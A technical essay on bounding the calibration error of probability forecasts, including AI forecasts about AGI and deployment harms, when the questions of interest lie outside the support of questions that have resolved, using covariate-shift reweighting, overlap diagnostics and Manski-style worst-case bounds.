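# Bounding calibration error on questions that resolvable questions do not resemble

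## What calibration error is, and why resolved questions may not determine it

A probability forecast assigns a number between 0 and 1 to a yes-or-no question. A single answer tells us little about whether the forecast was good, since a 70% forecast of rain may still have been a good one if the day stays dry. Forecasters are therefore graded on batches of forecasts, a practice that began in meteorology. For example, it should rain on about 70% of the days for which the forecast was 70%. A forecaster who passes this check at every level is *calibrated*, and calibration error measures how far a forecaster falls short.

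Checking calibration requires answers, which arrive quickly for many questions. On 5 September 2026, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting tournament, for the first time. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, two more AI systems finished in the top five, on questions that would resolve by September.

Forecasts about artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI systems that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people) have no such record. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted by language models and checked by human researchers, gives two reasons for doubt. The arrival of AGI is a one-time event that has not happened, so nobody can score forecasters on it. And forecasters who are well calibrated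 on short, sharply worded questions may be badly calibrated on long, fuzzy ones.

That was early in 2026, and the first reason now needs a qualification. In September NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said much the same. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither named a definition or a test. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, evidently regards the matter as open, since Inc. Russia reports that in late November he raised his probability of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65%. Some dated forecasts have also come due and failed. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), the scorecard of a small website, marks Elon Musk's forecast of an AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 as missed. But the record of missed deadlines is lopsided, because until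 AGI arrives, every forecast of "AGI by such a date" that comes due will resolve "no", however good or bad the forecaster. No AGI forecast has yet resolved "yes" by an agreed test.

The same difficulty arises whenever someone relies on a forecast about something new, because the forecaster's record covers different questions from the ones the decision depends on. For example, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues' Scientist AI proposal would allow an action only if an AI system estimated a low probability that the action would cause harm.

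### Forecasts, frequencies and two sets of questions

Let $x$ be the recorded features of a question, such as its topic, time horizon and wording. The forecast $p(x)$ is the probability the system gives to "yes" on a question with features $x$. The true conditional frequency $\mu(x)$ is the share of questions with features $x$ whose true answer is "yes". Let $Y=1$ if the true answer is "yes" and $Y=0$ if it is "no".

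We assume that each question has a true answer, even if nobody ever learns it. Not every question meets this assumption. "Will AGI exist by 2030?" has no answer until someone defines AGI, and Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, notes that the term's meaning has shifted since it was used in technical papers. Once the term is defined, the question has an answer, whether or not anyone can check it.

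The source $S$ is the distribution of questions that resolve. The target $T$ is the distribution of questions that someone wants to rely on. To get the calibration error on the target, sort the questions into bins $B_1,\dots,B_K$ by forecast, so that every question in $B_k$ carries the same forecast $v_k$. (Forecasters who report whole percentages do this sorting by themselves; for others one rounds.) Then

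$$CE_T=\sum_{k=1}^{K} T(B_k)\,\big|\,v_k-E_T[Y\mid B_k]\,\big|,$$

where $T(B_k)$ is the share of target questions in the bin and $E_T[Y\mid B_k]$ is the share of those whose true answer is "yes". The same formula with $S$ in place of $T$ gives the error on resolved questions. Suppose a forecaster said 10% on a hundred questions, of which 16 came true, and 60% on another hundred, of which 50 came true. The gaps are 0.06 and 0.10, and the calibration error is 0.08.

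Definitions of calibration error vary a little. Park, Bastani and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrated Prediction with Covariate Shift via Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, average the squared gap. Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2020), in *Distribution-free binary classification*, require the gap to stay below some $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\alpha$. They also show that if a scoring function's values cover a whole interval, as those of standard parametric models do, no recalibration method built on it can guarantee calibration for every possible distribution, even as the amount of data grows without limit. Such guarantees are possible with finitely many bins, which is a reason for binning beyond convenience.

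A forecaster who gives every question the overall rate of "yes" is perfectly calibrated but useless, as Park and colleagues remark. Calibration also depends on the set of questions as well as the forecaster. Suppose the answer is "yes" for 20% of short-horizon questions and 60% of long-horizon questions, and the forecaster answers 30% to everything. If three quarters of the resolved questions $S$ are short-horizon, the overall rate is $0.75\times0.2+0.25\times0.6=0.30$ and the calibration error on $S$ is zero. If three quarters of the target questions are long-horizon, the rate there is 0.50, and the same forecaster has a calibration error of 0.20.

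In that example, $S$ and $T$ differ in which questions they contain, but $\mu(x)$ is the same in both. Statisticians call this *covariate shift*. The assumption that $\mu(x)$ is the same can fail. A question of the form "Will X happen by 2040?" resolves before 2040 only if X happens, so all such questions that resolve early resolve "yes", whatever the rate of "yes" among the rest.

The *support* of $S$ is the region of features where resolved questions occur. *Overlap* holds if every target question lies in that region, and the off-support share $\lambda$ is the fraction of target questions outside it.

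Identification concerns what unlimited data would settle. A quantity is *point identified* if infinitely many resolved questions, together with the stated assumptions, would fix its value. It is *partially identified* if they would leave a set of possible values, called the *identified set*. A bound is *sharp* if it is an edge of that set. The calibration error on $S$ is trivially point identified. Whether the error on $T$ is also point identified depends on overlap.

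### Reweighting, and the step at which it fails

Under covariate shift and overlap, resolved questions do determine the target's calibration error. Let $1_k(x)$ equal 1 if the forecast $p(x)$ falls in bin $k$ and 0 otherwise, and write $D_k=E_T[1_k(X)\,(p(X)-Y)]$ for the signed gap that bin $k$ contributes, so that $CE_T=\sum_k|D_k|$. With a countable set of possible features,

$$D_k=\sum_x T(x)\,1_k(x)\,\big(p(x)-\mu(x)\big)$$

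$$=\sum_x S(x)\,\frac{T(x)}{S(x)}\,1_k(x)\,\big(p(x)-\mu(x)\big)$$

$$=E_S\big[\,w(X)\,1_k(X)\,(p(X)-Y)\,\big],\qquad w(x)=\frac{T(x)}{S(x)}.$$

The first line uses the definition of $\mu$. The second multiplies and divides by $S(x)$. The third uses covariate shift to replace $\mu(x)$ with the answers of resolved questions that have the same features. The weight $w$ is the density ratio of $T$ to $S$, so a resolved question counts for more if its kind is more common in the target than among resolved questions. In the example above, short-horizon questions get weight 1/3 and long-horizon ones get weight 3. The weighted rate of "yes" is $0.75\times\tfrac13\times0.2+0.25\times3\times0.6=0.50$, which matches the correct target rate without using any target answers.

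Estimating $w$ does not require target answers either. Park and colleagues train a classifier, called a source-discriminator, to predict from the features alone whether an example came from $S$ or $T$. When trained on equal numbers of both, the ideal discriminator gives an example the probability $g(x)=1/(1+w(x))$ of coming from the source, so $w(x)=1/g(x)-1$. For forecasting, one therefore has to write down the target questions, which is feasible, but does not have to wait for them to resolve.

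All of this depends on dividing by $S(x)$. If some target questions have features that no resolved question has, $S(x)=0$ there and the ratio is undefined. Park and colleagues therefore require the source's support to contain the target's. Large but finite ratios are also a problem. Their upper bound on the target's calibration error multiplies the discriminator's excess error by $(1+U)^4$, where $U$ is the largest weight allowed, and for $U=10$ that factor is 14,641.

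To see what is missing, call the off-support region $Z$, so that $S(Z)=0$ and $T(Z)=\lambda$. Carrying out the same steps on the rest leaves

$$D_k=E_S\big[w(X)\,1_k(X)\,(p(X)-Y)\big]+\sum_{x\in Z}T(x)\,1_k(x)\,\big(p(x)-\mu(x)\big).$$

Resolved questions supply the first term but no information about the second. Software will compute the weighted average from resolved questions alone without warning, but the result omits a fraction $\lambda$ of the target. If the analyst rescales the weights to average 1, which is common practice, the result is the calibration error of the overlapping part of the target, mislabeled as that of the whole target.

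The covariate shift assumption, that $\mu$ is "the same in both" source and target, does not cover the gap. Park and colleagues state it only for features that have positive probability under both distributions. It is hard to see how else to state it, because features outside the source's support have no source frequency for the target frequency to equal.

Describing the questions more coarsely may restore overlap. If $x$ includes the calendar date, no future question lies in the support of the past questions, but without the date, some might. Covariate shift then becomes a stronger claim, because $\mu$ must agree across questions that differ in the omitted features. Park and colleagues automate something similar by training a feature map under which source and target examples look alike. This may help in practice, since they report better calibration than competing methods in their experiments,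 but a map can make two kinds of question indistinguishable even if their answers are not equally likely to be "yes". Checking whether they are equally likely requires target answers.

### Two worlds with the same resolved data

The argument so far shows only that one method fails. A short construction of a type standard in statistics shows that every other method that uses only resolved questions also fails.

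Take two possible worlds, A and B. They share the forecaster $p$, the distributions $S$ and $T$, and the value of $\mu$ everywhere on the support of $S$. They differ on $Z$:

$$\mu_A(x)=p(x),\qquad \mu_B(x)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } p(x)<\tfrac12,\\ 0 & \text{if } p(x)\ge\tfrac12.\end{cases}$$

In world A the forecaster is perfectly calibrated off the support. In world B the answer is "yes" to every off-support question with a forecast below one half and "no" to all other off-support questions. A bin with forecast $v$ then has a gap of $\max(v,1-v)$, so the off-support calibration error is at least 0.5.

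Now compare the data. The probability of drawing $n$ resolved questions with features $x_1,\dots,x_n$ and answers $y_1,\dots,y_n$ is

$$\prod_{i=1}^{n} S(x_i)\,\mu(x_i)^{y_i}\,\big(1-\mu(x_i)\big)^{1-y_i}.$$

Every $x_i$ lies in the support of $S$, where $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ coincide, so the product has the same value in both worlds for every dataset and every $n$. A test that rejects world A 5% of the time when A is true also rejects it 5% of the time when B is true, so it does no better than rejecting at random 5% of the time. An estimator of the off-support calibration error has the same distribution in both worlds. Since the correct values are 0 in one world and at least 0.5 in the other, its average absolute error is at least 0.25 in at least one of them. A Bayesian who starts with odds of 100 to 1 in favour of A ends with the same odds, because the likelihood ratio is 1.

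Suppose 1,000 target questions each ask whether a particular deployment of an AI system will lead to serious harm, and a forecaster gives 3% on all of them. The forecaster is calibrated on the 600 that resemble resolved questions, and the other 400 don't resemble any. In world A, harm follows in 12 of the 400, and the calibration error across all 1,000 is zero. In world B, harm follows in all 400, and the error is $0.4\times0.97=0.388$. In an intermediate world where harm follows in 80 of the 400, the error is $0.4\times0.17=0.068$. The resolved data fit all three worlds equally well.

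More resolved questions of the same kinds do not help, because they reduce only sampling error. With 100 independent resolved questions in the 70% bin of a calibrated forecaster, the observed frequency of "yes" has a standard error of about 0.046; with 10,000 it is about 0.005. The difference between worlds A and B stays the same size however large the sample is.

In practice the two problems can be hard to tell apart. *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a November 2026 Astral Codex Ten essay that draws on conversations at the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), reports that human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress year after year. Some of the experts see no special defect in this, because capabilities are correlated and the repeated misses may amount to one large miss. That would be sampling error with a very small effective sample. Others suspect that the usual method, starting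 from a historical base rate and adjusting a little, does not work for AI. If they are right, a good record on other subjects, however large, is poor evidence about forecasts of AI.

Data of a new kind can help, because once a question in $Z$ resolves, its region joins the support. FRI is trying a version of this for causal questions ("what would this policy change?"), whose answers nobody observes in real life. Its researchers use Freeciv, an open-source clone of the strategy game Civilization. They can reload a saved game, change one thing and watch the result, so causal questions resolve inside the game. Applying the finding to real policy still requires assuming that forecasters lose about as much accuracy in moving from ordinary to causal questions in the game as they do in the world.

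A forecaster who is right about everything checkable and wrong about everything else may not exist, and a reader could reasonably put world B's probability at one in a million. That judgement links $\mu$ off the support to the forecaster's behaviour on it, and the link comes from the reader's beliefs about forecasters, since the resolved questions are the same whether or not B holds. Less extreme failures have been observed. Astral Codex Ten reports that, about a year before the essay, FRI tested whether AI systems' skill on ordinary questions carried over to conditional ones ("if this party wins, how likely is a crash?") and found that they did significantly worse. That result concerns overall forecasting performance rather than calibration alone, and the systems have improved since, but it shows skill on one type of question failing to carry over to another in a case that could be checked.

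### How the theory of distribution shift states the problem

The point comes from the theory of *domain adaptation*, which studies learning from labelled examples of one distribution to predict on another. *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) traces the theory's hardness results to Shai Ben-David and colleagues, who in 2010 considered a learner with labelled source examples and unlabelled target examples. They proved that covariate shift, in which only the distribution of features changes, is not enough for such a learner to succeed. The two feature distributions must also be similar, and some single rule available to the learner must do well on both distributions. If either condition is missing, there are cases in which every algorithm fails. Two 2012 papers added further assumptions, including a limit on the density ratio, and still found hard cases,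 partly because the number of examples needed could become unmanageable. These theorems concern learning a good predictor, and the two-worlds argument concerns grading a fixed one, but both rely on being able to change labels that have not been observed.

Later work mostly looked for inequalities: the error on the target is at most the error on the source plus some measure of how far the distributions differ. Most of the learning bounds that Redko and colleagues tabulate contain a term that nobody can estimate from the data at hand. Chen and Xia (2025), in *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts*, trace such a term back to missing support. They start from the definition of conditional probability. Under a distribution $S$, the function $\mu$ is unique only up to regions that $S$ gives probability zero; on such a region one may assign it any values at all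 without contradicting anything about $S$. The average of $\mu$ over the target then splits into two parts,

$$E_T[\mu(X)]=\sum_{x\notin Z}T(x)\,\mu(x)+\sum_{x\in Z}T(x)\,\mu(x),$$

and $S$ leaves the second part free. Other fields, they observe, usually assume the difficulty away: measure theory asks for absolute continuity, causal inference for positivity, importance sampling for overlapping supports. (With continuous features, absolute continuity is the condition the density ratio really needs. It is a little stronger than overlap of supports, since $T$ might concentrate on a single point inside the support of $S$ that $S$ itself hits with probability zero.)

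A year later the argument returned as a formal lemma in Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*. Their main exhibit is an inequality of 2019 by Zhao and colleagues, which in the present notation reads

$$\epsilon_T\le\epsilon_S+d(S,T)+\min\big\{E_S|\mu_S-\mu_T|,\;E_T|\mu_S-\mu_T|\big\}.$$

Here $\epsilon_S$ and $\epsilon_T$ are a predictor's average errors on source and target, $d$ is a distance between the two mixes of questions, and the last term, the *concept shift*, measures how much the answers themselves differ between source and target. If the target includes questions that the source does not, the average of $|\mu_S-\mu_T|$ over $T$ includes values of $\mu_S$ on $Z$, which are arbitrary. If the source also includes questions that the target does not, the average over $S$ likewise includes arbitrary values of $\mu_T$. The inequality then becomes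 loose, and no sample is enough to estimate its last term.

Chen and Xia fix the definition by comparing source and target answers at neighbouring points instead of at the same $x$. They pair each target point with nearby source points using optimal transport, which moves one distribution onto the other with the least total movement, and compare answers across the pairs. The resulting quantity is defined even when the supports do not match, and their algorithm estimates it from labelled data. But the comparison requires the target's answers as well as the source's, which are available for two collections of labelled images but not for AGI questions that have not resolved.

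Their words "ill-defined" and "arbitrary" need care when applied to forecasts. "Ill-defined" is correct for $\mu$ as a property of $S$. Given that every target question has a true answer, though, $\mu$ on $Z$ is well defined as a property of $T$, and so is the target's calibration error, but resolved questions do not determine it. "Arbitrary" is somewhat too strong because frequencies lie between 0 and 1, so the free part of the average above lies between 0 and $\lambda$. If 5% of the target falls outside the support, then under covariate shift the overall rate of "yes" on the target can vary by at most five percentage points, whatever the unseen answers are.

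## Measuring how much of the target lies outside the resolvable support

The first practical step is to estimate the off-support share $\lambda$. This requires a list of target questions (or a random sample from one), features that describe both the target questions and the resolved ones, and a rule for deciding whether a target question counts as supported. The estimate is the share of target questions that fail the rule. If 60 of 300 sampled questions fail, the estimate is 0.20, with a standard error of $\sqrt{0.2\times0.8/300}\approx0.023$. Sampling error usually matters less than the choice of features or rule, which can move the estimate from near 0 to near 1.

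Repeating the count in each forecast bin can show whether the unsupported questions are concentrated in one of them. If $\lambda_k$ is the unsupported share of bin $B_k$, then $\lambda=\sum_k T(B_k)\lambda_k$. Suppose 100 of 1,000 target questions are unsupported, and 90 of those 100 are among the 200 questions with a forecast of 3%. Then $\lambda$ is 0.10, but $\lambda_k$ for the 3% bin is 0.45. Someone who acts only when the estimated probability of harm is low relies on that bin alone.

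### Questions that have not resolved and questions that cannot

*Structural* non-overlap means that questions of some kind, such as "Would the war have ended sooner under a different president?", can never resolve, so $S(x)=0$. *Practical* non-overlap means that such questions could resolve but few or none have, as with questions about the first year of a newly created regulator. Susmann, McClean and Díaz (2025), in *Non-overlap Average Treatment Effect Bounds*, draw the same distinction for medical treatments. The average effect of a treatment is impossible to identify under structural non-overlap but remains identified under practical non-overlap, although estimates of it typically have a very large variance.

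A combination of characteristics and treatment may be missing from the data because it can't occur or because it is rare and the sample happened to miss it. Zivich, Cole and Westreich (2022), in *Positivity*, give a table in which 15 people with a certain combination of characteristics took a treatment and nobody with that combination went without it. They imagine two populations that could have produced the table, one in which such people can never go untreated and one in which 1% of them do. Even in the second population, the chance of finding no untreated person among 15 is $0.99^{15}\approx0.86$, so the empty cell is very weak evidence for the first, and deciding between them takes background knowledge.

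For forecasting, that means knowing how people come to ask questions and how the questions resolve. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, study a close relative of this problem in hospitals, where many outcomes appear in the data only for patients whom a doctor chose to test. They separate the chance that a source case has a recorded outcome from the density ratio between source and target. To do the same here, let $q(x)$ be the distribution of all questions people have asked, and $r(x)$ the chance that a question with features $x$ has resolved by now. Then

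$$S(x)=\frac{q(x)\,r(x)}{\sum_{x'}q(x')\,r(x')}.$$

If $q(x)=0$, someone can write questions of that kind and wait for them to resolve, but if $r(x)=0$, writing more of them doesn't help. Ulichney and Coston also assume that, among cases with the same features, whether a case resolves is unrelated to its answer. This assumption fails for questions like the earlier "Will X happen by 2040?". As they note, we can't test it directly from the data, though we can partly test whether $r(x)$ is above zero.

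### Choosing the features

Whether overlap holds also depends on how one describes the questions. In the earlier example of short- and long-horizon questions, omitting the horizon makes source and target look identical, so every weight is 1 and the estimated target rate is 0.30 instead of the true 0.50. Including the horizon corrects the estimate. But if one also includes the exact wording, the companies involved and the date, no target question matches any resolved one.

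Causal inference has the same trade-off. The usual reason to record many characteristics of each patient is that it makes it more plausible that treated and untreated patients with the same record are comparable. But D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017) point out in *Overlap in Observational Studies with High-Dimensional Covariates* that a richer record also makes it easier to predict who received the treatment, and overlap fails for any subgroup where the prediction becomes perfect. In forecasting, comparability corresponds to $\mu(x)$ being the same for resolved and target questions.

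The extreme case is to use "resolvable" itself as a feature. Every resolved question has it, so overlap fails by construction for every unresolvable target question, however much data is collected. Leaving the feature out restores overlap, provided the other features match, but requires assuming that unresolvable questions come true as often as resolvable ones with the same other features. That may be reasonable if the questions can't be resolved because a statistics office stopped publishing a series, but it is much less reasonable if they can't be resolved because they concern events without precedent.

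Dropping a feature does no harm if the answer doesn't depend on it. Pournaderi (2026), in *Sketched Calibration for Conformal Prediction under Covariate Shift*, gives an example with two features, in which only the first affects the answer and only the second differs between source and target, so discarding the second removes the shift. If a discarded feature does affect the answer, part of the shift can reappear as a difference in $\mu$ between source and target, which Pournaderi calls *leakage*. For yes-or-no questions, leakage is the average absolute difference in the frequency of "yes" after discarding the feature, so in the horizon example it is $0.50-0.30=0.20$. Reweighting on the remaining features cannot remove it.

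A natural way to describe a forecasting question is by its embedding, the list of numbers with which a language model represents a text. Training can then adjust the representation until source and target look alike, as Park and colleagues do with their feature map. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath, 2019) gives an example in which this can fail badly. In a square centred on the origin, source points lie in the upper-left and lower-right quarters and target points lie in the other two. The label is 1 in the upper half and 0 in the lower half. Source and target share no region, so $\lambda=1$. If we keep only one coordinate, whichever it is, source and target have identical distributions, so $\lambda=0$, and a simple threshold predicts every source label correctly. The threshold is also right on every target point if we keep the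 vertical coordinate, but wrong on every one if we keep the horizontal. We cannot tell which coordinate to keep from the source data and the unlabelled target points.

Johansson and colleagues then bound a predictor's average loss on the target by a sum of three terms. The first is the source loss, reweighted wherever the source density is at least $\varepsilon$. The second is the largest possible loss times a measure of missing support: the share of the target, minus the share of the source, that lies where the source density is below $\varepsilon$ and no higher than the target's. If none of the source lies in that region, this difference is $\lambda$. One can estimate both terms from source data and unlabelled target data. The third is the information that the representation loses about target labels beyond what it loses about source labels, and nobody can estimate it without target labels.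 This term is zero if the representation is invertible, but an invertible representation can't improve the support.

Missing support doesn't imply bad predictions. In a standard benchmark that Johansson and colleagues discuss, the source contains images of handwritten digits, and the target contains digits laid over colour photographs, which have probability zero under the source. Models trained only on the source still classified more than 55% of target images correctly, compared with about 10% for random guessing. Accuracy exceeded 95% with target labels, but measuring either accuracy required those labels.

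### Deciding which questions count as supported

The classifier that supplies the weights for reweighting can also define the boundary of the resolvable support. Each question's score should come from a version of the classifier that wasn't trained on that question. Since $w(x)=1/g(x)-1$, where $g(x)$ is the estimated probability that the question came from the source, a cut-off of $g=0.05$ excludes target questions with weights above 19. The share of target questions below the cut-off estimates $\lambda$ at that cut-off, and it makes sense to report several cut-offs. The estimate can also depend on the classifier's settings. When Zivich and colleagues fitted a random forest to their small table, requiring at least ten people in each final group gave probabilities close to those of a logistic regression, but requiring only five could give the empty cell a probability of exactly zero.

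With many features, small differences add up. Suppose there are 400 independent yes-or-no features, each present in 50% of resolved questions and 60% of target questions. Strictly speaking $\lambda=0$, since every combination has positive probability in the source. But a typical resolved question has about 200 of the features and a typical target question about 240, with a standard deviation of about 10, so a classifier that merely counts features is right about 98% of the time. D'Amour and colleagues prove that if $g$ always stays between $\eta$ and $1-\eta$, no classifier can be right more often than $1-\eta$. Here, then, $\eta$ is at most about 0.02. A version of their argument for the target alone gives a lower bound on the unsupported share. If some classifier has accuracy $A$ on an equal mix of resolved and target questions, then for any cut-off $c\le\tfrac12$,

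$$T\big(g(X)<c\big)\;\ge\;1-\frac{2(1-c)(1-A)}{c}.$$

With $A=0.98$ and $c=0.1$, at least 64% of target questions have weights above 9. (In this example the true figure is about 93%.)

Another option is to measure the distance from each target question to the nearest resolved question, which smoothness bounds will also need. In *Predicting into unknown space*, Meyer and Pebesma (2020) developed a version for environmental maps, which often cover regions without field samples. They scale each feature by its standard deviation in the training data and multiply it by its importance in the model. Then they divide the distance from a new point to the nearest training point by the average distance between training points. To set the cut-off, they compute the same index for each training point, using the nearest point outside its own cross-validation fold, and take the 95th percentile. In 972 simulated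 mapping tasks, the prediction error inside the cut-off differed from the cross-validation error by only 0.002 on average, while the prediction error outside it was considerably higher. The software paper *waywiser* (2023) attributes a different cut-off, the 75th percentile plus 1.5 times the interquartile range, to a 2021 paper by the same researchers.

The index is the same whether the nearest resolved question is a lone outlier or one of hundreds. *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (2024) addresses this weakness by also counting the training points nearby. The scaling causes a worse problem for forecasting. If a feature has the same value in every resolved question, its standard deviation is zero and no model can learn its importance from those questions. Software that drops such features would drop the ones that set the target apart.

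Distances also become uninformative in high dimensions. In the 400-feature example, a target question and a resolved question differ on 200 features on average, and so do two resolved questions. If there are 1,000 resolved questions and all features are equally important, the nearest resolved question is about 92% as far away as the average one. Nearest-neighbour distances therefore have essentially the same distribution for target questions and resolved questions, and Meyer and Pebesma's cut-off would accept about 95% of the target questions, even though the classifier would reject most of them.

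The third tool is a density cut-off, which keeps only regions where resolved questions are common enough. Literal support is of little use here because a normally distributed feature has the whole real line as its support. In *Characterization of Overlap in Observational Studies*, Oberst, Johansson and colleagues (2019) look for the smallest region that contains at least a share $\alpha$ of the data. They scatter random points evenly over the feature space, then search for a rule that covers that share of the real cases and as few random points as possible. They also apply a classifier cut-off inside that region. A classifier isn't enough on its own because it can give a middling probability to a point far from both groups. Their rules are readable, and one for forecasting might be "horizon under a year, and the topic is elections or economics".

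Density estimates quickly run short of data as the number of features grows. Twenty yes-or-no features allow more than a million combinations, and 10,000 resolved questions occupy less than 1% of them. Any estimate for the rest comes from smoothing and depends on the smoothing method. *Feasible Dose-Response Curves for Continuous Treatments Under Positivity Violations* (2025) makes the same point about continuous treatments, whose exact values rarely repeat. When the tools disagree badly, reading a few dozen of the disputed questions is probably more informative than trying a fourth tool.

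### The cost of thin overlap

Even when overlap holds, it can be too thin to be useful. The standard measure of how thin it is is the chi-square divergence, $\chi^2=E_S[w(X)^2]-1$, which is 0 when every weight is 1. In the horizon example, it is $0.75\times(1/3)^2+0.25\times3^2-1\approx1.33$. When overlap fails, the divergence is infinite.

The reweighted estimate of a bin's signed calibration gap is an average of $w(X)\,1_k(X)\,(p(X)-Y)$ over $m$ resolved questions. Since $p(X)-Y$ lies between $-1$ and $1$, the variance of this average is at most $E_S[w(X)^2]/m$, so its standard error is at most $\sqrt{(1+\chi^2)/m}$.

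Pournaderi proves a result with the same scaling for conformal prediction, a method that outputs a set of possible answers meant to contain the true one with some chosen frequency, such as 90%. "Calibration error" there means the gap between the chosen and the actual frequency. Under covariate shift with known, bounded weights, the error of the reweighted method is of order $\sqrt{(1+\chi^2)/m}$, up to a logarithmic factor. Isaev, Conrad and colleagues (2026), in *Conformalized Quantile Regression and Minimax Limits of Fixed-Score Calibration*, constructed a case in which no rule for choosing the threshold can beat that rate, and Pournaderi gives a short proof of a similar limit. In effect, $m$ resolved cases are worth $m/(1+\chi^2)$. Ignoring constants and logarithms:

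| $\chi^2$ | Effective number of cases if $m=1{,}000$ | $\sqrt{(1+\chi^2)/m}$ if $m=1{,}000$ | Cases needed to bring it down to 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0.032 | 400 |
| 10 | 91 | 0.105 | 4,400 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.0 | 400,400 |

In the last row the error is as large as the whole range of a frequency, so a thousand resolved questions give almost no information about the target. Small differences across many features can make $\chi^2$ this large. Each feature that is present in 50% of resolved questions and 60% of target questions multiplies $1+\chi^2$ by 1.04. With 61 such features $\chi^2$ is about 10, with 176 it is about 1,000, and with all 400 it is about 6.5 million. In Pournaderi's simulation with $\chi^2\approx500$ and $m=500$, 38% of the prediction sets contained every possible answer. Using only one well-chosen feature cut that to 8%, and the sets contained the true answer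 92.3% of the time, compared with the intended 90%.

### Trimming the target

The common remedy is trimming, or dropping the target questions with $g$ below a cut-off and estimating the calibration error on the rest. A cut-off at $g=0.05$ caps the weights at 19. If it removes a fifth of the target, the rescaled weights are at most $19/0.8\approx24$, and 1,000 resolved questions have an effective sample size of at least 42, however large $\chi^2$ was before trimming.

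But after trimming, the estimate describes a different set of questions. That set can be small when there are many features, as D'Amour and colleagues warn. In the 400-feature example, dropping questions with weights above 9 leaves about 7% of the target. In the earlier case of 1,000 AI deployments, the trimmed estimate covers only the 600 on which the forecaster is calibrated and omits the other 400.

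Trimming is therefore harmless if the decision-maker doesn't rely on the forecaster for any question beyond the cut-off. This requires a rule that they can apply to a new question when it arises. Oberst and colleagues want readable rules for a similar reason, and compare them to the eligibility criteria that clinical trials publish so that doctors know which patients the results cover.

If the decision-maker can't ignore those questions, the evaluation has to include them. Susmann and colleagues do this for treatment effects by estimating the effect where overlap is adequate and allowing outcomes elsewhere to take any possible value. The width of their bounds equals the share of cases that fail the chosen overlap cut-off, so a stricter cut-off reduces the variance of the estimate but widens the bounds.

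## The bound that needs no assumptions

In the earlier example of 1,000 AI deployments, the calibration error was zero in world A and 0.388 in world B. No world consistent with the resolved questions has a larger error than world B, because harm already follows all 400 unsupported deployments there. The error must therefore lie between zero and 0.388, whatever the unseen answers are.

The economist Charles Manski worked out this kind of bound for surveys that lose track of some respondents. *Anatomy of the Selection Problem* (Manski 1988, published in a journal in 1989) illustrates it with a study of homeless people in Minneapolis. Researchers interviewed a random sample in December 1985 and looked for the same people six months later to learn what share had a home. They found 64 of the 106 men, and 21 of those 64 had a home. If none of the 42 missing men had one, the share among all 106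 was 21/106, or about 0.20. If all of them did, it was 63/106, or about 0.59. Assuming the missing men resembled the others would have given 21/64, or about 0.33, but nobody could check that assumption from the survey. The researchers found 14 of the 31 women, and 3 of those 14 had a home, so the interval for women runs from 0.10 to 0.65.

The width of each interval is the share of people missing, 0.40 for men and 0.55 for women, regardless of what the others reported. The method only requires the outcome to have a smallest and a largest possible value, which a yes-or-no answer always has. Manski suspected that economists had overlooked the bound partly because they mostly studied the logarithm of wages, which has no obvious upper limit, and partly because they were fixated on estimating a single value.

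Manski (1990), in *Nonparametric Bounds on Treatment Effects*, applied the idea to causal questions. As the blog post *Mostly Unidentified?* (2019) explains, nobody can observe how untreated people would have done with the treatment, so that missing average is replaced with its lowest and highest possible values. Suppose 30% of people received a treatment and the outcome is yes or no. The average outcome if everyone were treated then has a bound of width 0.7, and the average if nobody were treated has one of width 0.3. The bound on the difference has width 1, whatever share of people were treated. Without data the effect could lie anywhere from −1 to 1, so the bound halves the range, but it always contains zero and so can never establish on its own that a policy helps.

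### From missing answers to calibration error

In bin $B_k$, let $m_k$ be the frequency of "yes" among supported target questions, which one estimates by reweighting resolved questions, and let $u_k$ be the unknown frequency among unsupported ones. The target frequency in the bin is

$$f_k=(1-\lambda_k)\,m_k+\lambda_k\,u_k .$$

Since $u_k$ can be anything from 0 to 1, $f_k$ lies between

$$a_k=(1-\lambda_k)\,m_k\qquad\text{and}\qquad b_k=(1-\lambda_k)\,m_k+\lambda_k .$$

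Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2024), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, make the same split when they estimate how well a new decision rule would have done, using records with no examples of some of its actions. If they assume only that outcomes lie in a known range, they get an analogue of Manski's bounds.

The 64 men found in the Minneapolis survey belonged to the group the researchers wanted to know about, whereas resolved questions only stand in for the supported target questions. The estimate of $m_k$ therefore still assumes covariate shift, and the bound avoids assumptions only about the unsupported answers. An analyst who also distrusts covariate shift would have to count every target question as unsupported.

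The forecast $v_k$ is known for every question in the bin, resolved or not. If it lies between $a_k$ and $b_k$, the smallest possible gap is zero, and otherwise it is the distance to the nearer edge. The largest possible gap is the distance to the farther edge. In symbols,

$$d_k^-=\max\{0,\;a_k-v_k,\;v_k-b_k\},\qquad d_k^+=\max\{v_k-a_k,\;b_k-v_k\},$$

and adding up the bins gives

$$\sum_k T(B_k)\,d_k^-\;\le\;CE_T\;\le\;\sum_k T(B_k)\,d_k^+ .$$

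To prove that these bounds are sharp, we need a possible world for every value between them. For each bin, we pick any $u_k$ between 0 and 1, set $\mu(x)=u_k$ for the bin's unsupported questions, and leave $\mu$ unchanged everywhere else. The resolved data are as likely as before, for the same reason they were equally likely in worlds A and B. No question belongs to two bins, so a choice in one bin doesn't restrict the others, and all the bins can have their largest gaps at once, or all their smallest. If we vary the $u_k$ continuously from one set of choices to the other, $CE_T$ passes through every value in between, so the identified set is the whole interval.

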